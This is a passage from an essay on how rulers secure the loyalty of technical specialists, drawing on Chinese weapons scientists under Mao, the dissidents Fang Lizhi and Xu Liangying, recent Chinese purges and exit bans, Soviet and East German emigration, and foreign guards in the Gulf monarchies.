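The Party was harsher with many others who had returned from the United States. In the early 1950s it ran a Thought Reform campaign to teach intellectuals Marxism and make them loyal. Local Party branches used the campaign to humiliate scientists and force some to confess to crimes they had not committed. In 1957 Mao invited people to criticise the Party and then punished many who did. He branded about 300,000 of them "rightists", including 167 scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The institute that worked on the bomb suffered less than the rest of the Academy.

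### What changed when the Soviet advisers left

At first, China expected to build the bomb with Soviet help. In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised it a prototype, but in June 1959 the Soviets postponed delivery indefinitely, and a year later they withdrew all their advisers. Chinese scientists who had been assisting these advisers now had to design the weapons themselves.

Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons programmes, learned that local Party committees were treating scientists as mere technicians and sending them to do physical labour in the countryside. He told the Party committee of the missile programme, "If you ask them to do the work you have to trust them." In July 1961 the Party issued his Fourteen Points, instructing officials to trust scientists politically and let them spend five days of the six-day week on their work. Most scientists also received promotions and higher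 pay in this period.

China was then in a famine, so food was a reward too. Nie recalls in his memoirs that he asked the navy and regional army commands for pork, fish and soybeans, and gave the food to technical staff.

The timing suggests that a ruler treats specialists better once he can't replace them. Soviet advisers had been substitutes for Chinese scientists, and the Party issued the Fourteen Points about a year after the advisers left. But the famine had discredited the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise China rapidly, and the Party was relaxing many policies. Scientists might therefore have gained something even if the advisers had stayed. Wang thinks concern for national security mattered more than any loosening of ideology.

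China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *China Builds the Bomb*, a history by John Lewis and Xue Litai, Soviet help was critical at the start, but the Chinese did most of the work without foreign assistance.

### Whom the bomb protected

In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against his rivals in the Party and anyone he considered bourgeois. Young militants called Red Guards carried out much of it. Of 170 senior Academy scientists in the Beijing area, 131 came under attack. Across the Academy, 106 scientists died because of political repression.

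Prime minister Zhou Enlai and Nie tried to keep the campaign away from the weapons. They moved the Academy's weapons institutes into Nie's defence commission. *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* (Kulacki 2015) reports that Red Guards were seizing trains all over the country as China prepared to test a nuclear-armed missile in October 1966. Managers at the plant that stored the warheads feared that the Guards would seize the train due to take the warheads to the test site, so they telephoned Zhou for help. Nie also got Zhou to ban wall posters, mass protests and "struggle sessions" (where crowds denounced and abused their victims) at the nuclear complex.

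The test went ahead as planned. Kulacki warns that historians can't check Chinese accounts of these events because the original records are closed. If the accounts are right, the managers were afraid of a crowd seizing the train rather than a scientist taking a warhead.

Some people inside the programmes turned on one another. In the ministry that built missiles, most of the scientists and engineers joined one faction, and most of the office staff and manual workers joined another. In January 1967, rebels removed Qian Xuesen and other leaders from their posts for several months, until Zhou reinstated them. On 8 June 1968, members of the workers' faction beat Yao Tongbin to death at his home. Yao was a metallurgist with a doctorate from Birmingham who directed research on missile materials. Zhou then assigned armed guards to protect several hundred scientists and engineers.

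Zhao Jiuzhang, who had led the satellite project, also died as a result of the repression. The government needed both men, but the people who attacked scientists were often not acting on its orders. Many thought they were serving Mao, who had told them to attack privileged experts without saying which ones to leave alone. A ruler who stirs up the public against an elite may have trouble protecting the members he needs.

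Yao's ministry also shows that technical staff can organise without wanting to overthrow the ruler. Both factions claimed to support Mao, but they still damaged his missile programme. If they had been running a drone fleet, each might have tried to use it against the other.

Nie himself came under attack for the Fourteen Points. He apologised to Mao for having done more to encourage scientists than to criticise them.

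China relied on loyal guards long after this. Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game* describes visits by American experts to Chinese nuclear sites. The visitors found that security was not a high priority and that China trusted "politically reliable" guards to protect the weapons. A government that relies on its guards' loyalty instead of better physical security has to care what they believe.

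In 1999 the government gave a special medal to 23 scientists who had worked on the bombs, missiles and satellite. The recipients included Qian Xuesen, as well as Yao and Zhao, who had died three decades earlier.

### Fang Lizhi's argument from physics to politics

Fang Lizhi, who became China's best-known scientific dissident, began his career in the bomb programme. In 1957 he, his future wife Li Shuxian and a friend started writing a letter to the Party with suggestions about education. The campaign against rightists began before they had finished. Nobody else knew about the letter, but they confessed to it out of loyalty. The government removed Fang, then 21, from the bomb programme and sent him to do hard labour. The Party later expelled him. As a rightist he could not publish research under his own name, so he used a pseudonym for his first paper.

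During the Cultural Revolution, Fang had to work in a coal mine. He secretly took one physics book and taught himself general relativity from it in the evenings. In 1972 he published mainland China's first modern paper on cosmology. This was risky because the Party's official philosophy held that space and time must be infinite, while the big bang theory allowed them to be finite. A group in Shanghai that campaigned against relativity prepared to attack him politically. But these campaigns were weakening by then, and many members of such groups later took up relativity themselves.

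H. Lyman Miller's book *Science and Dissent in Post-Mao China* (1996) traces the politics of Fang and his ally Xu Liangying to the norms of scientific work. A physicist shouldn't accept a theory just because an important person believes it, and needs to be free to doubt it, test it and publish the results. If the Party could be wrong about the size of the universe, it could also be wrong about how to govern China, and people should be free to say so. According to The Independent, Fang's constant theme was that politics, like science, must respect universal laws. On this view, the Party can't define human rights for itself.

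Fang's step from science to politics is open to challenge, because no experiment can show that people have a right to free speech. A government can also let physicists argue about physics while it censors everything else, roughly as China did under the Fourteen Points. But that arrangement lasted only about five years, because nothing stopped the Party from ending it. This supports a more practical version of Fang's argument, that scientific freedom is insecure without political freedom.

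Xu Liangying had helped the Communists to power as a member of the underground Party in the 1940s. He was then a student of Wang Ganchang, a physicist who later helped design China's bomb. The Nationalists' slogan was that the state was supreme and the military came first. Xu wrote a couplet for Wang's makeshift laboratory declaring that science was supreme and physics came first. In 1957 the Party branded Xu a rightist and sent him back to his home town to do manual labour. He later translated Einstein's works and became a historian of science.

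### The expulsion and the open letters

After Mao's death in 1976, the Party readmitted Fang, and in 1984 he became vice-president of the University of Science and Technology of China. He criticised Party dogma in popular lectures. In December 1986, students in more than a dozen cities demonstrated for greater freedom. Fang tried to persuade students at his university to stay on campus, but China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, still held him partly responsible for the protests.

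Deng told the Party's general secretary, Hu Yaobang, to expel Fang and two writers, Liu Binyan and Wang Ruowang. Hu refused and lost his job. The Party expelled Fang in January 1987 and removed him from the vice-presidency, but let him work as an astronomer in Beijing.

The Party also sent copies of Fang's essays to its regional offices so that members could criticise them, but this won him new readers. Letters of support arrived, and The New York Review of Books summed up their message to the Party as "anything you are against, we are for". A later batch of letters discussed democracy and human rights in more detail.

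On 6 January 1989, Fang wrote to Deng asking him to free Wei Jingsheng and all other political prisoners. Wei was an electrician who went to prison in 1979 after arguing that China could not modernise its economy without democracy, as *Open Letter to Deng Xiaoping* explains. In an account published by Human Rights in China, Fang recalls that letters to Chinese leaders usually went unread, but that he had a little hope for this one because Deng was already "concerned about" him.

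Others soon wrote their own letters. In February the poet Bei Dao organised one that 33 people signed, mostly writers and scholars, including the elderly novelist Bing Xin. Later that month Xu organised another, which 42 people signed, many of them scientists. After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June, the government used Fang's letter as evidence that he had masterminded them, according to the 8964 Museum. Fang and Li, who had not taken an active part in the protests, took refuge in the American embassy and stayed there for a year.

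In 1995 Xu wrote another appeal, asking the government to release political prisoners and reverse its verdict on the 1989 protests. Poole reported that 45 elderly scholars and activists backed it. The South China Morning Post's *June 4 verdict reversal urged* identified one of them as Wang Ganchang, who had taught Xu half a century earlier.

### Which scientists dissented

Fang and Xu worked in fields with no military use when they dissented. Wang Ganchang, the clearest case of a weapons scientist who joined them, was in his late eighties when he signed.

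If a weapons programme removes people who express doubts, those who remain will look loyal even if the work has no effect on their beliefs. Fang might have spent his career on the bomb if the government had not thrown him out. The apparent loyalty of weapons scientists therefore does not show that weapons work makes people loyal. A ruler with enough specialists to choose from can reduce dissent among his operators without persuading anyone.

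The weapons scientists could also get leaders to listen without protesting. In March 1986, Wang Ganchang and three colleagues wrote to Deng to propose a large programme of research in advanced technology, and he approved it within two days. Evan Feigenbaum's book *China's Techno-Warriors* (2003) traces this programme to the weapons projects, whose leaders had long argued that China's strength depended on technology. Deng already wanted what the four scientists proposed. Less than a year later, he ordered the expulsion of Fang, who had instead asked for limits on Deng's power.

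The habit of open argument fits Fang and Xu better than the other two explanations considered for the Soviet dissenters, bargaining power and knowledge of harm. They had little bargaining power, and Fang wrote mainly about freedom, not about what Chinese weapons might do. But thousands of other scientists had the same training and stayed silent.

Fang and Xu had also been persecuted in the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957. In late 1986, they and Liu Binyan invited other former rightists to a meeting to commemorate it. Many scientists may have learned from the persecution to keep quiet, but it also gave a few a shared grievance and a reason to contact one another.

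Personal ties also mattered. Xu could ask his old teacher to sign a petition, much as the Soviet mathematicians who met in Gelfand's seminar could ask one another. Few weapons scientists had worked so closely with a petition organiser, and staying in touch with one would have been dangerous for those still doing secret work.

### Engineers as rulers

Mao admitted in 1956 that the Party's Central Committee had few scientists or specialists, and that people could reasonably doubt its ability to direct scientific work. After his death, the Party brought many engineers into its leadership. By 2002, all nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party, had trained in engineering or a related field. Four had studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

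In the 1950s China had two elites, educated families and Communist officials, who distrusted each other. Many of the officials came from peasant families and had little schooling. Mao attacked both elites in the Cultural Revolution, and Joel Andreas argues in *Rise of the Red Engineers* (2009), a study of Tsinghua University, that these attacks drove them together. After Mao died, they merged into a single ruling class whose members had both degrees and Party careers.

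Tsinghua had been preparing such people since the 1950s by choosing promising students to supervise other students' political education while finishing their own engineering courses. Hu Jintao, who led China from 2002 to 2012, was one of these student supervisors. The Party could watch them for years before giving them any power, which was probably easier than winning over established specialists.

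Promoting engineers into the leadership benefits a ruler in two ways. A leader who understands engineering is harder to deceive than Beria was, and an ambitious engineer has a safer route to power than a coup. But engineers who become leaders stop doing engineering. By the time Hu led China, he had not worked on a dam for decades. Their success might inspire the people who still run the machines, but most of those people know they will never join the Politburo.

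### Party branches and political study

The Party also organises engineers who will never be leaders. Its constitution requires a branch in any workplace with at least three Party members, and Chinese law requires companies to let the branch operate. In state-owned firms, the Party committee discusses important decisions before the managers make them. The Party has weaker formal powers in private technology firms, but a branch can still hold study meetings and recommend people for promotion.

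A party branch has an advantage over the secret policemen Beria placed in nuclear plants, because its members can be engineers who understand the work. But they may also protect their colleagues. Party membership is a poor test of belief too. It can help a career, so an engineer who thinks the ideology is nonsense has good reason to join and say nothing.

In 2019 the Party and government issued guidelines on promoting the "spirit of scientists". The guidelines put patriotism first among six qualities, which also include innovation and teamwork. Official accounts of this spirit often use Qian Xuesen and the other weapons scientists as examples. The choice is shrewd, because a scientist who doubts Marxism may still admire a man who gave up a career in California to work for his country. Wang Zuoyue's history suggests that patriotism brought many scientists back to China.

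The Party launched a phone app for political study in the same year. Users earn points by reading articles and taking quizzes, but an engineer can finish a quiz without agreeing with the answers. Nobody seems to have measured whether the app or the campaign has made scientists more loyal. Huang's research on Chinese students suggests that such efforts may do more to convince people that the government is in control than to win their loyalty.

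### The removals of 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 the government has removed many senior people from the weapons industry. It announced an investigation of Tan Ruisong, former head of the main military aircraft company, in August 2024, and the Party expelled him for corruption the following February. The Straits Times' *China removes 3 lawmakers with defence-sector ties after top general probed* reports that three more people lost their seats in the national legislature in February 2026, with no reason announced: Zhou Xinmin, another former head of the aircraft company; Luo Qi, chief engineer of the state nuclear company; and Liu Cangli, who ran China's nuclear weapons laboratory from 2015 to 2024.

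In March 2026, three names disappeared from the website of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, again without explanation. MGR Online's *ข้อมูลผู้เชี่ยวชาญระดับสูงด้านอาวุธนิวเคลียร์-ขีปนาวุธของจีน หายลึกลับจากเว็บไซต์สถาบันวิศวกรรมแห่งชาติ* identifies them as Wu Manqing, a radar expert, Wei Yiyin, a missile designer, and Zhao Xiangeng, who ran the nuclear weapons laboratory from 2008 to 2015. Zhao and Liu had led the laboratory for a combined 16 years. *China targets face of international space cooperation in corruption crackdown* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in June the authorities began investigating Bian Zhigang, a senior defence-industry official.

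Outsiders can only guess why the purge spread to the arms industry. Corruption is the most obvious explanation, since weapons managers handle large contracts. bb.lv's *Чистки в армии КНР перекинулись на военную индустрию, заметили на Тайване* (2026) quotes two other explanations from Taiwan. One analyst attributes the purge to reports that Chinese weapons failed in combat in Venezuela and Iran. Another thinks that officers arrested in the earlier army purge, which reached the country's top general, Zhang Youxia, informed on people in the industry.

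The army's newspaper had accused Zhang Youxia of undermining the system that gives President Xi Jinping final authority over the military. RMF24's *Trzęsienie ziemi w chińskiej armii. "Lecą" kolejne głowy* infers from the removals that political control matters more to Beijing than steadily modernising the army. That could be true, but a government that wanted better weapons would also remove managers who took bribes or sold it faulty radar.

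None of these people is known to have dissented. Their removal shows that technical importance and long service no longer protect a Chinese weapons scientist, if they ever did. China can remove such people partly because it now has many qualified replacements. Most were also managers or former managers, whose absence would not immediately stop a weapon from working.

### Why the Chinese and Soviet records differ

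Chinese weapons scientists were less safe under Mao than Soviet ones were under Stalin after 1945, even though both rulers needed them. Stalin's police carried out his terror, so he could tell Beria to leave the physicists alone. Mao encouraged crowds and factions that nobody fully controlled, so Zhou had to use armed guards to protect scientists from them. China also produced no dissident like Sakharov, who had designed a hydrogen bomb and received his country's highest honours before he broke with the government. Fang lost his place in the bomb programme before he had achieved anything that might have protected him. Wang Ganchang had such achievements, but he signed Xu's appeal only at the end of his career. The government included him among the 23 medallists in 1999, after his death.

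## Leaving the country as a bargaining threat

An engineer who is unhappy with his ruler can protest or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these choices voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave, but that exit can also weaken voice, because the people who would complain most effectively are often the first to leave.

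For most of its history, East Germany fitted the second half of this argument. Critics moved to West Germany, or the government expelled them, and the opposition at home stayed weak. In a 1993 essay on the country's collapse, Hirschman explained why exit and voice reinforced each other in 1989. Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans that September, and tens of thousands left within weeks. Their public departure convinced many people who had been loyal or resigned that something was badly wrong. In Leipzig, where some demonstrators had chanted that they wanted to get out, others began to chant that they were staying, which worried the government more. The government opened the Berlin Wall on 9 November.

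The effect of exit depends partly on how many people leave at once and who notices. An engineer who moves quietly to Singapore leaves the ruler with one fewer critic, but if fifty leave in a week, the remaining staff learn what their colleagues think of the regime, which the ruler may have spent years trying to hide.

### The price of keeping a specialist

A specialist stays if:

pay + status at home ≥ outside option − cost of leaving

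A staff member's outside option is what he could get by leaving the ruler's service, which in this case is a job abroad. The drawbacks of leaving include moving, learning a new language and being separated from his family.

Suppose an engineer could earn $400,000 a year abroad. Leaving would feel as bad to him as losing $100,000 a year, and he values his status at home at $50,000. His ruler must pay him at least $250,000. If an exit ban makes leaving so dangerous that its cost rises to $300,000, the ruler can pay him $50,000. With 1,000 such engineers, the ban appears to save $200 million a year. (Rivals at home may still bid up the pay of people with scarce skills.)

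The ban also has costs. Suppose each engineer's work is worth $1 million a year to the ruler. If resentment makes the engineers 10 percent less productive, he loses $100,000 on each. He might lose another $50,000 on each if they fall behind because they can no longer train abroad. He then gains only $50,000 a year on each engineer who stays, and loses $750,000 a year on each one who leaves before the ban begins. With these numbers, the ban pays only if fewer than about 63 of the 1,000 leave before it begins.

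Expecting a ban on emigration can make people leave who would otherwise have stayed. Suppose an engineer is $20,000 a year better off at home, but sees a 30 percent chance that conditions will worsen so much that he would be $200,000 a year better off abroad. If the border will stay open, he should wait, because he can always leave later. Compared with staying for good, waiting is worth $60,000 a year to him on average, and leaving now is worth $46,000. But if he sees more than about a 23 percent chance that the border will close before he knows how things turn out, he should leave now. A ruler who lets people guess that a ban is coming may therefore lose engineers who had no complaint about their pay.

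### East Germany and the Soviet Union

About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, from a population of roughly 18 million. West German records for 1954 to 1961 include about 17,000 engineers and technicians and more than 3,000 doctors. Leaving was easy because they could take a train to West Berlin and find work in their own language.

The East German government tried to keep valued specialists from leaving for the West by giving them individual contracts with high salaries, better pensions and promises about their children's education. It had to make these concessions because others were already leaving. In August 1961 the government built the Wall, and the next month the official trade unions launched a campaign asking workers to produce more in the same time for the same money. That would have been harder to ask while workers could still leave.

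The Soviet Union had closed borders, but in the early 1970s it began to let more Jews emigrate. In August 1972 it introduced an education tax on emigrants with degrees, supposedly to recover what the state had spent on teaching them. By contemporary accounts, a graduate of Moscow State University owed about 12,000 rubles, or nearly eight years' pay at the average wage. In the bargaining condition, the tax raises the cost of leaving without banning it. The tax also exposed the government to the charge of selling its citizens, because most applicants could pay only with help from abroad.

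U.S. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed denying normal tariffs and trade credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet government stopped collecting its tax on educated emigrants in the spring of 1973, while Congress was still debating the proposal. The Jackson-Vanik amendment became law in January 1975, and the Soviet government then rejected its trade agreement with the United States. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, though it recovered later in the decade as relations improved. The Americans seem to have gained more from threatening the sanction than from imposing it, although other quarrels between the two governments also affected emigration.

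The Soviet government often refused exit visas to Jews who had worked with secrets. Vladimir Slepak, a radio engineer who had worked on air defence, applied in 1970 and got his visa in 1987. Applicants also commonly lost their jobs. Some of the physicists who were refused visas started a weekly seminar in a Moscow flat to keep up with their subject, and visiting foreign scientists attended. The government had kept these people in the country, but it no longer benefited from their work and had given them a reason to meet.

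### Belarus and Russia

After the disputed presidential election in Belarus in August 2020, police beat and arrested thousands of protesters. More than 2,000 people in the technology industry signed an open letter calling for a new election and an end to the violence, and warning that specialists and companies would leave the country. Mikita Mikado, co-founder of the software company PandaDoc, offered money to police and security officers who resigned, to make it easier for them to quit. In September, police raided PandaDoc's Minsk office and arrested four of its employees.

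President Alexander Lukashenko did not give way, and many of the signatories' colleagues left. Poland created a special visa programme for Belarusian technology workers and issued tens of thousands of visas over the next three years, including those for family members. The industry kept growing for a while, and the heaviest losses came after Russia invaded Ukraine from Belarusian territory in February 2022. Official figures suggest that well over 10,000 more workers left the information and communications sector that year than joined it, though some of them will have changed profession without leaving the country.

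The threat probably failed because the regime did not depend on these tech workers to stay in power. Most wrote software for foreign customers. Their departure cost Lukashenko export earnings and taxes, but his riot police could work without them.

The Russian government reacted differently to its own losses. In March 2022 an industry association estimated that 50,000 to 70,000 technology workers had already left. That month President Vladimir Putin gave young employees of approved technology companies a deferment from military service, exempted the companies from profit tax for three years, and promised their staff mortgages at no more than 5 percent. If an ordinary mortgage cost 11 percent, a programmer who borrowed 10 million rubles would save about 600,000 rubles in the first year. He would also have to sell his flat if he emigrated, and could lose the low rate if he left the industry.

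When Putin called up reservists in September 2022, the defence ministry exempted graduates in listed technology jobs. The government gave up little by making this exception to its own policy, as with Stalin's reward to his bomb designers' children.

In December 2022 Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 technology workers were abroad and 80 percent of them still worked for Russian companies. Some legislators wanted to ban remote work from other countries. Shadayev opposed a general ban, which would have pushed these workers towards foreign employers. They kept some bargaining power after leaving the country because they could still quit their jobs.

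Nobody knows how many others would have left without the exemptions and mortgages. More men left after the September call-up, which suggests fear of the war mattered more to some of them than any benefit the government could offer.

### What Chinese law allows

China has recently tightened travel limits on people who work on AI. Some of these limits are public law, while others are known only from unnamed sources.

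The main public rule is State Council Order No. 841, which took effect on 15 September 2026. Under the text published by Xinhua, the commerce ministry and other central departments can stop a citizen from leaving if he breaks technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The authorities normally have to tell him in writing why he is barred and how he can appeal, but not if this might affect national security or a criminal investigation. In an explanation in *People's Daily*, officials from three government bodies said that some people had left China and then illegally transferred technology abroad.

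One clause requires immigration agencies to refuse officials and soldiers who ask for help obtaining foreign citizenship or residence against the rules, and to report them promptly. A security officer who is quietly preparing to leave therefore risks alerting his employer by asking an agency for help.

Much of this power predates the order. Existing law already let the government stop anyone who "may endanger national security or interests" from leaving, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026). The group objects that the new order widens the grounds for a ban and weakens the right to know about it. The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* notes that the order sets no time limit on bans for breaking export rules, and that the government had issued no detailed guidance on how to apply them.

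But the order does not require engineers in general to ask permission to travel. According to Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026), the government cannot use it to bar someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator has also said the rules are not aimed at ordinary travellers. How well these assurances protect people will depend on how officials use the order. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP, in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), that its terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

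The range of possible violations may also grow. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the export-control list, including the internal settings of some very large models. Open-source technology would be exempt. If the government adopts the draft, an engineer who shared controlled material with a foreign colleague could presumably face an exit ban under Order No. 841.

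### What unnamed sources describe

The travel limits on AI staff specifically are much less certain. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval before going abroad. The Straits Times carried the report as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Some engineers had previously only had to report their plans.

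By September the government had reportedly extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) says officials had already notified several people, but it was unclear whether every restricted person's family needed approval. The industry ministry did not respond to questions about either report.

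The published order requires a violation, whereas Bloomberg's sources say that officials choose people by how important they are to the country. If the sources are right, the approval system probably does not rest on the new order. It looks more like China extending to private companies the controls it has long placed on nuclear scientists and managers of state firms.

The best-known case is Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for about $2 billion. In March 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report based on unnamed sources, officials summoned two of Manus's founders to Beijing, questioned them about investment rules and told them they could not leave China. Mint's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* adds that they could still travel within the country, and that Reuters could not immediately confirm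 the report. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* says they had not been charged.

In April the government ordered Meta and Manus to undo the deal. In August, Hong Kong Economic Journal's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* relayed another *Financial Times* report that China planned to lift the travel ban and that the chief executive had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. If both reports are accurate, the government used the travel ban as a bargaining threat of its own and let the founders go once it had most of what it wanted.

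### Whether the limits are working

Chinese researchers have been coming home in greater numbers. Liu (2026), in *The returnees*, cites an analysis by *The Economist* of researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the Chinese researchers with postgraduate degrees from abroad, 12 percent had returned by 2019 and 28 percent by 2025. Liu attributes the change partly to American visa policy and partly to better opportunities in China, where a large technology company might offer a new graduate 2 to 3 million yuan a year to manage a technical team.

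Patriotism probably helps too. Zhu Song-Chun, an AI scientist who returned in 2020 after 28 years in the United States, has wept in public at a documentary about the rocket expert Qian Xuesen. But he reportedly told a friend he had gone back for resources he could never have had in America.

Most of this increase came before the reported approval system, so it is not evidence that the system works. The limits could even slow the increase. A researcher in California who might return to China for a few years has to consider whether she could leave again, which becomes less likely the better she does there. Damien Ma, who directs the research centre Carnegie China, told Liu that rewards keep talented people far more effectively than restrictions do.

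People also seem to be leaving earlier. Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* reports that founders still move to Singapore, but more discreetly, and that some arrive with little more than an idea, giving up Chinese subsidies to start their companies abroad. Leaving early would make sense if the government restricts only people it already considers important, because an ambitious engineer could avoid the restriction by leaving before he becomes one of them. But the evidence so far is a handful of cases, and some founders leave mainly to get American investment.

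Lost training is harder to measure. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, Li Yaqi, a researcher in Singapore, told CNA that movement between China and the United States had trained researchers, built companies and helped each country understand the other. Restrictions also interrupt ordinary work. After the Manus case, Liu reports, the founder of Shanda, which backs the AI company MiroMind, separated MiroMind's Chinese and foreign operations, banned them from sharing code and reduced staff travel between them. This protects China's secrets but also keeps foreign ideas from its engineers.

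### Leaving and threatening to leave

An individual gets most of his bargaining power from threatening to leave. Once he has gone, the regime has little reason to pay him unless he might come back or, like the Russians abroad, still does useful work for it. East Germany gave its individual contracts to specialists who had not yet left.

The threat to leave soon loses its force if nobody carries it out. A ruler cannot see how much an engineer wants to leave, so he judges partly by how many others have gone. Each departure therefore helps those who remain, as long as the ruler responds with better terms. If he closes the border instead, as East Germany did, the departures leave those who stayed worse off.

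OpenAI's staff could threaten to join Microsoft because nobody could stop them. A dictator who hears that all five of his engineers have foreign job offers can raise their pay or take their passports. His choice depends on how quickly he needs their work and how well force can secure it. Taking the passports costs less at first, but he may still prefer to pay if the work needs initiative, since an engineer who cannot leave can still do the minimum.

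The threat to leave is least useful to people with secret knowledge. The harm they could do abroad makes them more valuable, but it also gives the ruler a strong reason to hold them by force. A guard who knows the palace's defences would be foolish to mention an offer from a rival state. He would have to plan his departure in secret, so he couldn't use it to bargain for a higher salary, though leaving could still let him escape and seriously damage the ruler.

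Secrets go out of date, and some governments limit their travel restrictions accordingly. Russian law can stop a person from going abroad for up to five years after he last had access to highly classified information, or ten if a special commission agrees. The Soviet government was less predictable. In 1975 it refused to let Sakharov collect his Nobel Prize in Norway because he knew state secrets, though it had ended his access to them seven years earlier.

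Such a limit would help the operators of an automated regime very little. A ruler can change the access keys within minutes of an engineer's resignation, but he cannot make the engineer forget a weakness in the software. If the same engineer works on the monthly updates, his knowledge is always recent, and the waiting period begins only when he stops. The ruler would then want to keep him in the country for years after losing his work. (With foreign technicians he could make the opposite threat, to deport them.)

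An exit ban can also leave an engineer in a position to do harm. Slepak could not harm Soviet air defence after he lost his job, but an operator who has given up hope of leaving may still have access to the drones. The ban reduces what the ruler must offer to keep the operator, but it also gives the operator more reason to want a different ruler.

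## Foreign engineers and security staff in the Gulf monarchies

A ruler can hire foreign engineers and threaten to send them home, instead of forbidding engineers to leave and living with their resentment. In the Gulf monarchies, a foreigner usually needs an employer or another sponsor to live in the country legally, so losing a job can mean losing the right to stay. The Migration Policy Institute traces the separation of migrants from citizens to oil wealth. Governments had to decide who would share the money, so they defined citizenship mostly by descent and excluded everyone else.

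A foreigner also has no local tribe or home town to back him. An Indian engineer who seized an emir's drones could hardly make himself emir, and few citizens would march for him. Hiring abroad gives the ruler more candidates, so specialists are easier to replace and he can offer each one less to stay loyal.

Foreign staff may go home, take orders from another government or sell what they know. The threat of deportation deters only those who would be worse off elsewhere. Suppose two engineers each earn $300,000 a year, untaxed, in Abu Dhabi and expect to stay five more years. One could earn $60,000 a year at home in Egypt, so deportation would cost him $1.2 million. The other could take home $290,000 a year in California, so it would cost him $50,000. If a rival state offered each of them $500,000 for the access codes, and deportation were the only punishment, the Egyptian would lose money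 on average by accepting if his chance of being caught was above 42 percent. The Californian would still gain $450,000 if he were certain to be caught.

A ruler could threaten an employee from California with prison, but then he might have to deal with the American government. In November 2018 a court in Abu Dhabi sentenced Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student, to life in prison for spying. Britain protested, and the president of the United Arab Emirates pardoned him within a week.

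### How much of the work foreigners do

In 2024 foreigners made up 43 percent of the population in Oman, 44 percent in Saudi Arabia, 53 percent in Bahrain and 68 percent in Kuwait, according to national statistics compiled in *GCC* by GLMM, a research programme on Gulf migration. The UAE and Qatar gave no breakdown, but outside estimates commonly put foreigners at close to 90 percent in both.

Foreigners make up an even larger share of the workforce. Gulf News' *Nearly half of GCC jobs face disruption within 20 years, officials warn* cites an official who said that 19 million of the 24.6 million people employed in the six monarchies in the second quarter of 2024, or 77 percent, were foreigners. The count includes waiters and builders as well as engineers, so most of these workers could not stop anything important by staying at home. Still, foreign workers have never overthrown a Gulf monarchy,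 despite their numbers.

### Foreign guards

Bahrain's ruling family is Sunni, while the opposition consists mostly of Shia Islamic movements. *Sectarianism and Coup-Proofing Strategies in Bahrain* (Louer, 2013) argues that the regime has protected itself effectively by keeping Shias out of the security forces. It has filled many of the posts with Sunnis from countries such as Pakistan, Jordan and Yemen, and has given some of them citizenship. During the mass protests of March 2011, a foundation linked to Pakistan's military advertised in Pakistani newspapers for recruits to Bahrain's National Guard.

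A guard from Pakistan has no relatives among the protesters. He also has reason to fear the opposition, which has long objected to the government naturalising foreign recruits and might send him home if it won. Citizenship makes it harder for the government to deport him, but it gives his family more to lose if the regime falls.

Bahrain does not publish the number of foreigners in its forces, so it is hard to say how much of these recruits' reliability comes from being foreign and how much from pay or religion. The regime did not depend on them alone in 2011, since Saudi troops and Emirati police came to help.

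Louer adds that religion only partly explains this pattern of recruitment, which also reflects relations between rulers and armed forces that are common across the Gulf. She expects growing factionalism within the Bahraini regime to affect the security forces. A foreign guard who owes his job and passport to one prince may well side with that prince in a dispute within the ruling family.

Foreign officers have intervened in a ruling family's quarrel before. In July 1970, British officers serving in the Sultan of Oman's forces helped his son Qaboos depose him, and the British government knew of the plan beforehand. The officers helped choose the next sultan even though none of them could have taken the throne. A foreign engineer who controlled access to a drone fleet could similarly help a ruler's brother seize power.

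The UAE has gone further than most in giving foreigners military commands. Mike Hindmarsh, a retired Australian general, took charge of its Presidential Guard around 2010. In 2011 the *New York Times* reported that Erik Prince, founder of the security company Blackwater, was forming a battalion of 800 foreign soldiers for Abu Dhabi under a $529 million contract. Many were Colombians, and the battalion could be used to put down revolts, among other tasks. Prince reportedly wanted no Muslims in it because they might refuse to kill other Muslims. In 2015 the newspaper reported that the UAE had sent about 450 Latin American soldiers to fight in Yemen.

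The foreign soldiers were useful partly because they lacked the beliefs and ties that might have made a local soldier refuse an order. A ruler who hires them doesn't have to persuade them that a crowd deserves to be shot at, but he needs their home governments to keep tolerating the arrangement. American military retirees, for example, need their government's approval to work for a foreign one. The *Washington Post* found in 2022 that the US government had approved about 95 percent of more than 500 requests since 2015.

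### Project Raven

Project Raven was a hacking unit in which former American intelligence staff worked for the UAE. Reuters exposed it in January 2019, largely through Lori Stroud, who had worked for the US National Security Agency. She said that when she arrived, managers briefed her that the job was to defend the UAE from hackers, then told her in a second briefing straight afterwards that this was a cover story and the team would be doing the hacking. Its targets included the Emirati human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor.

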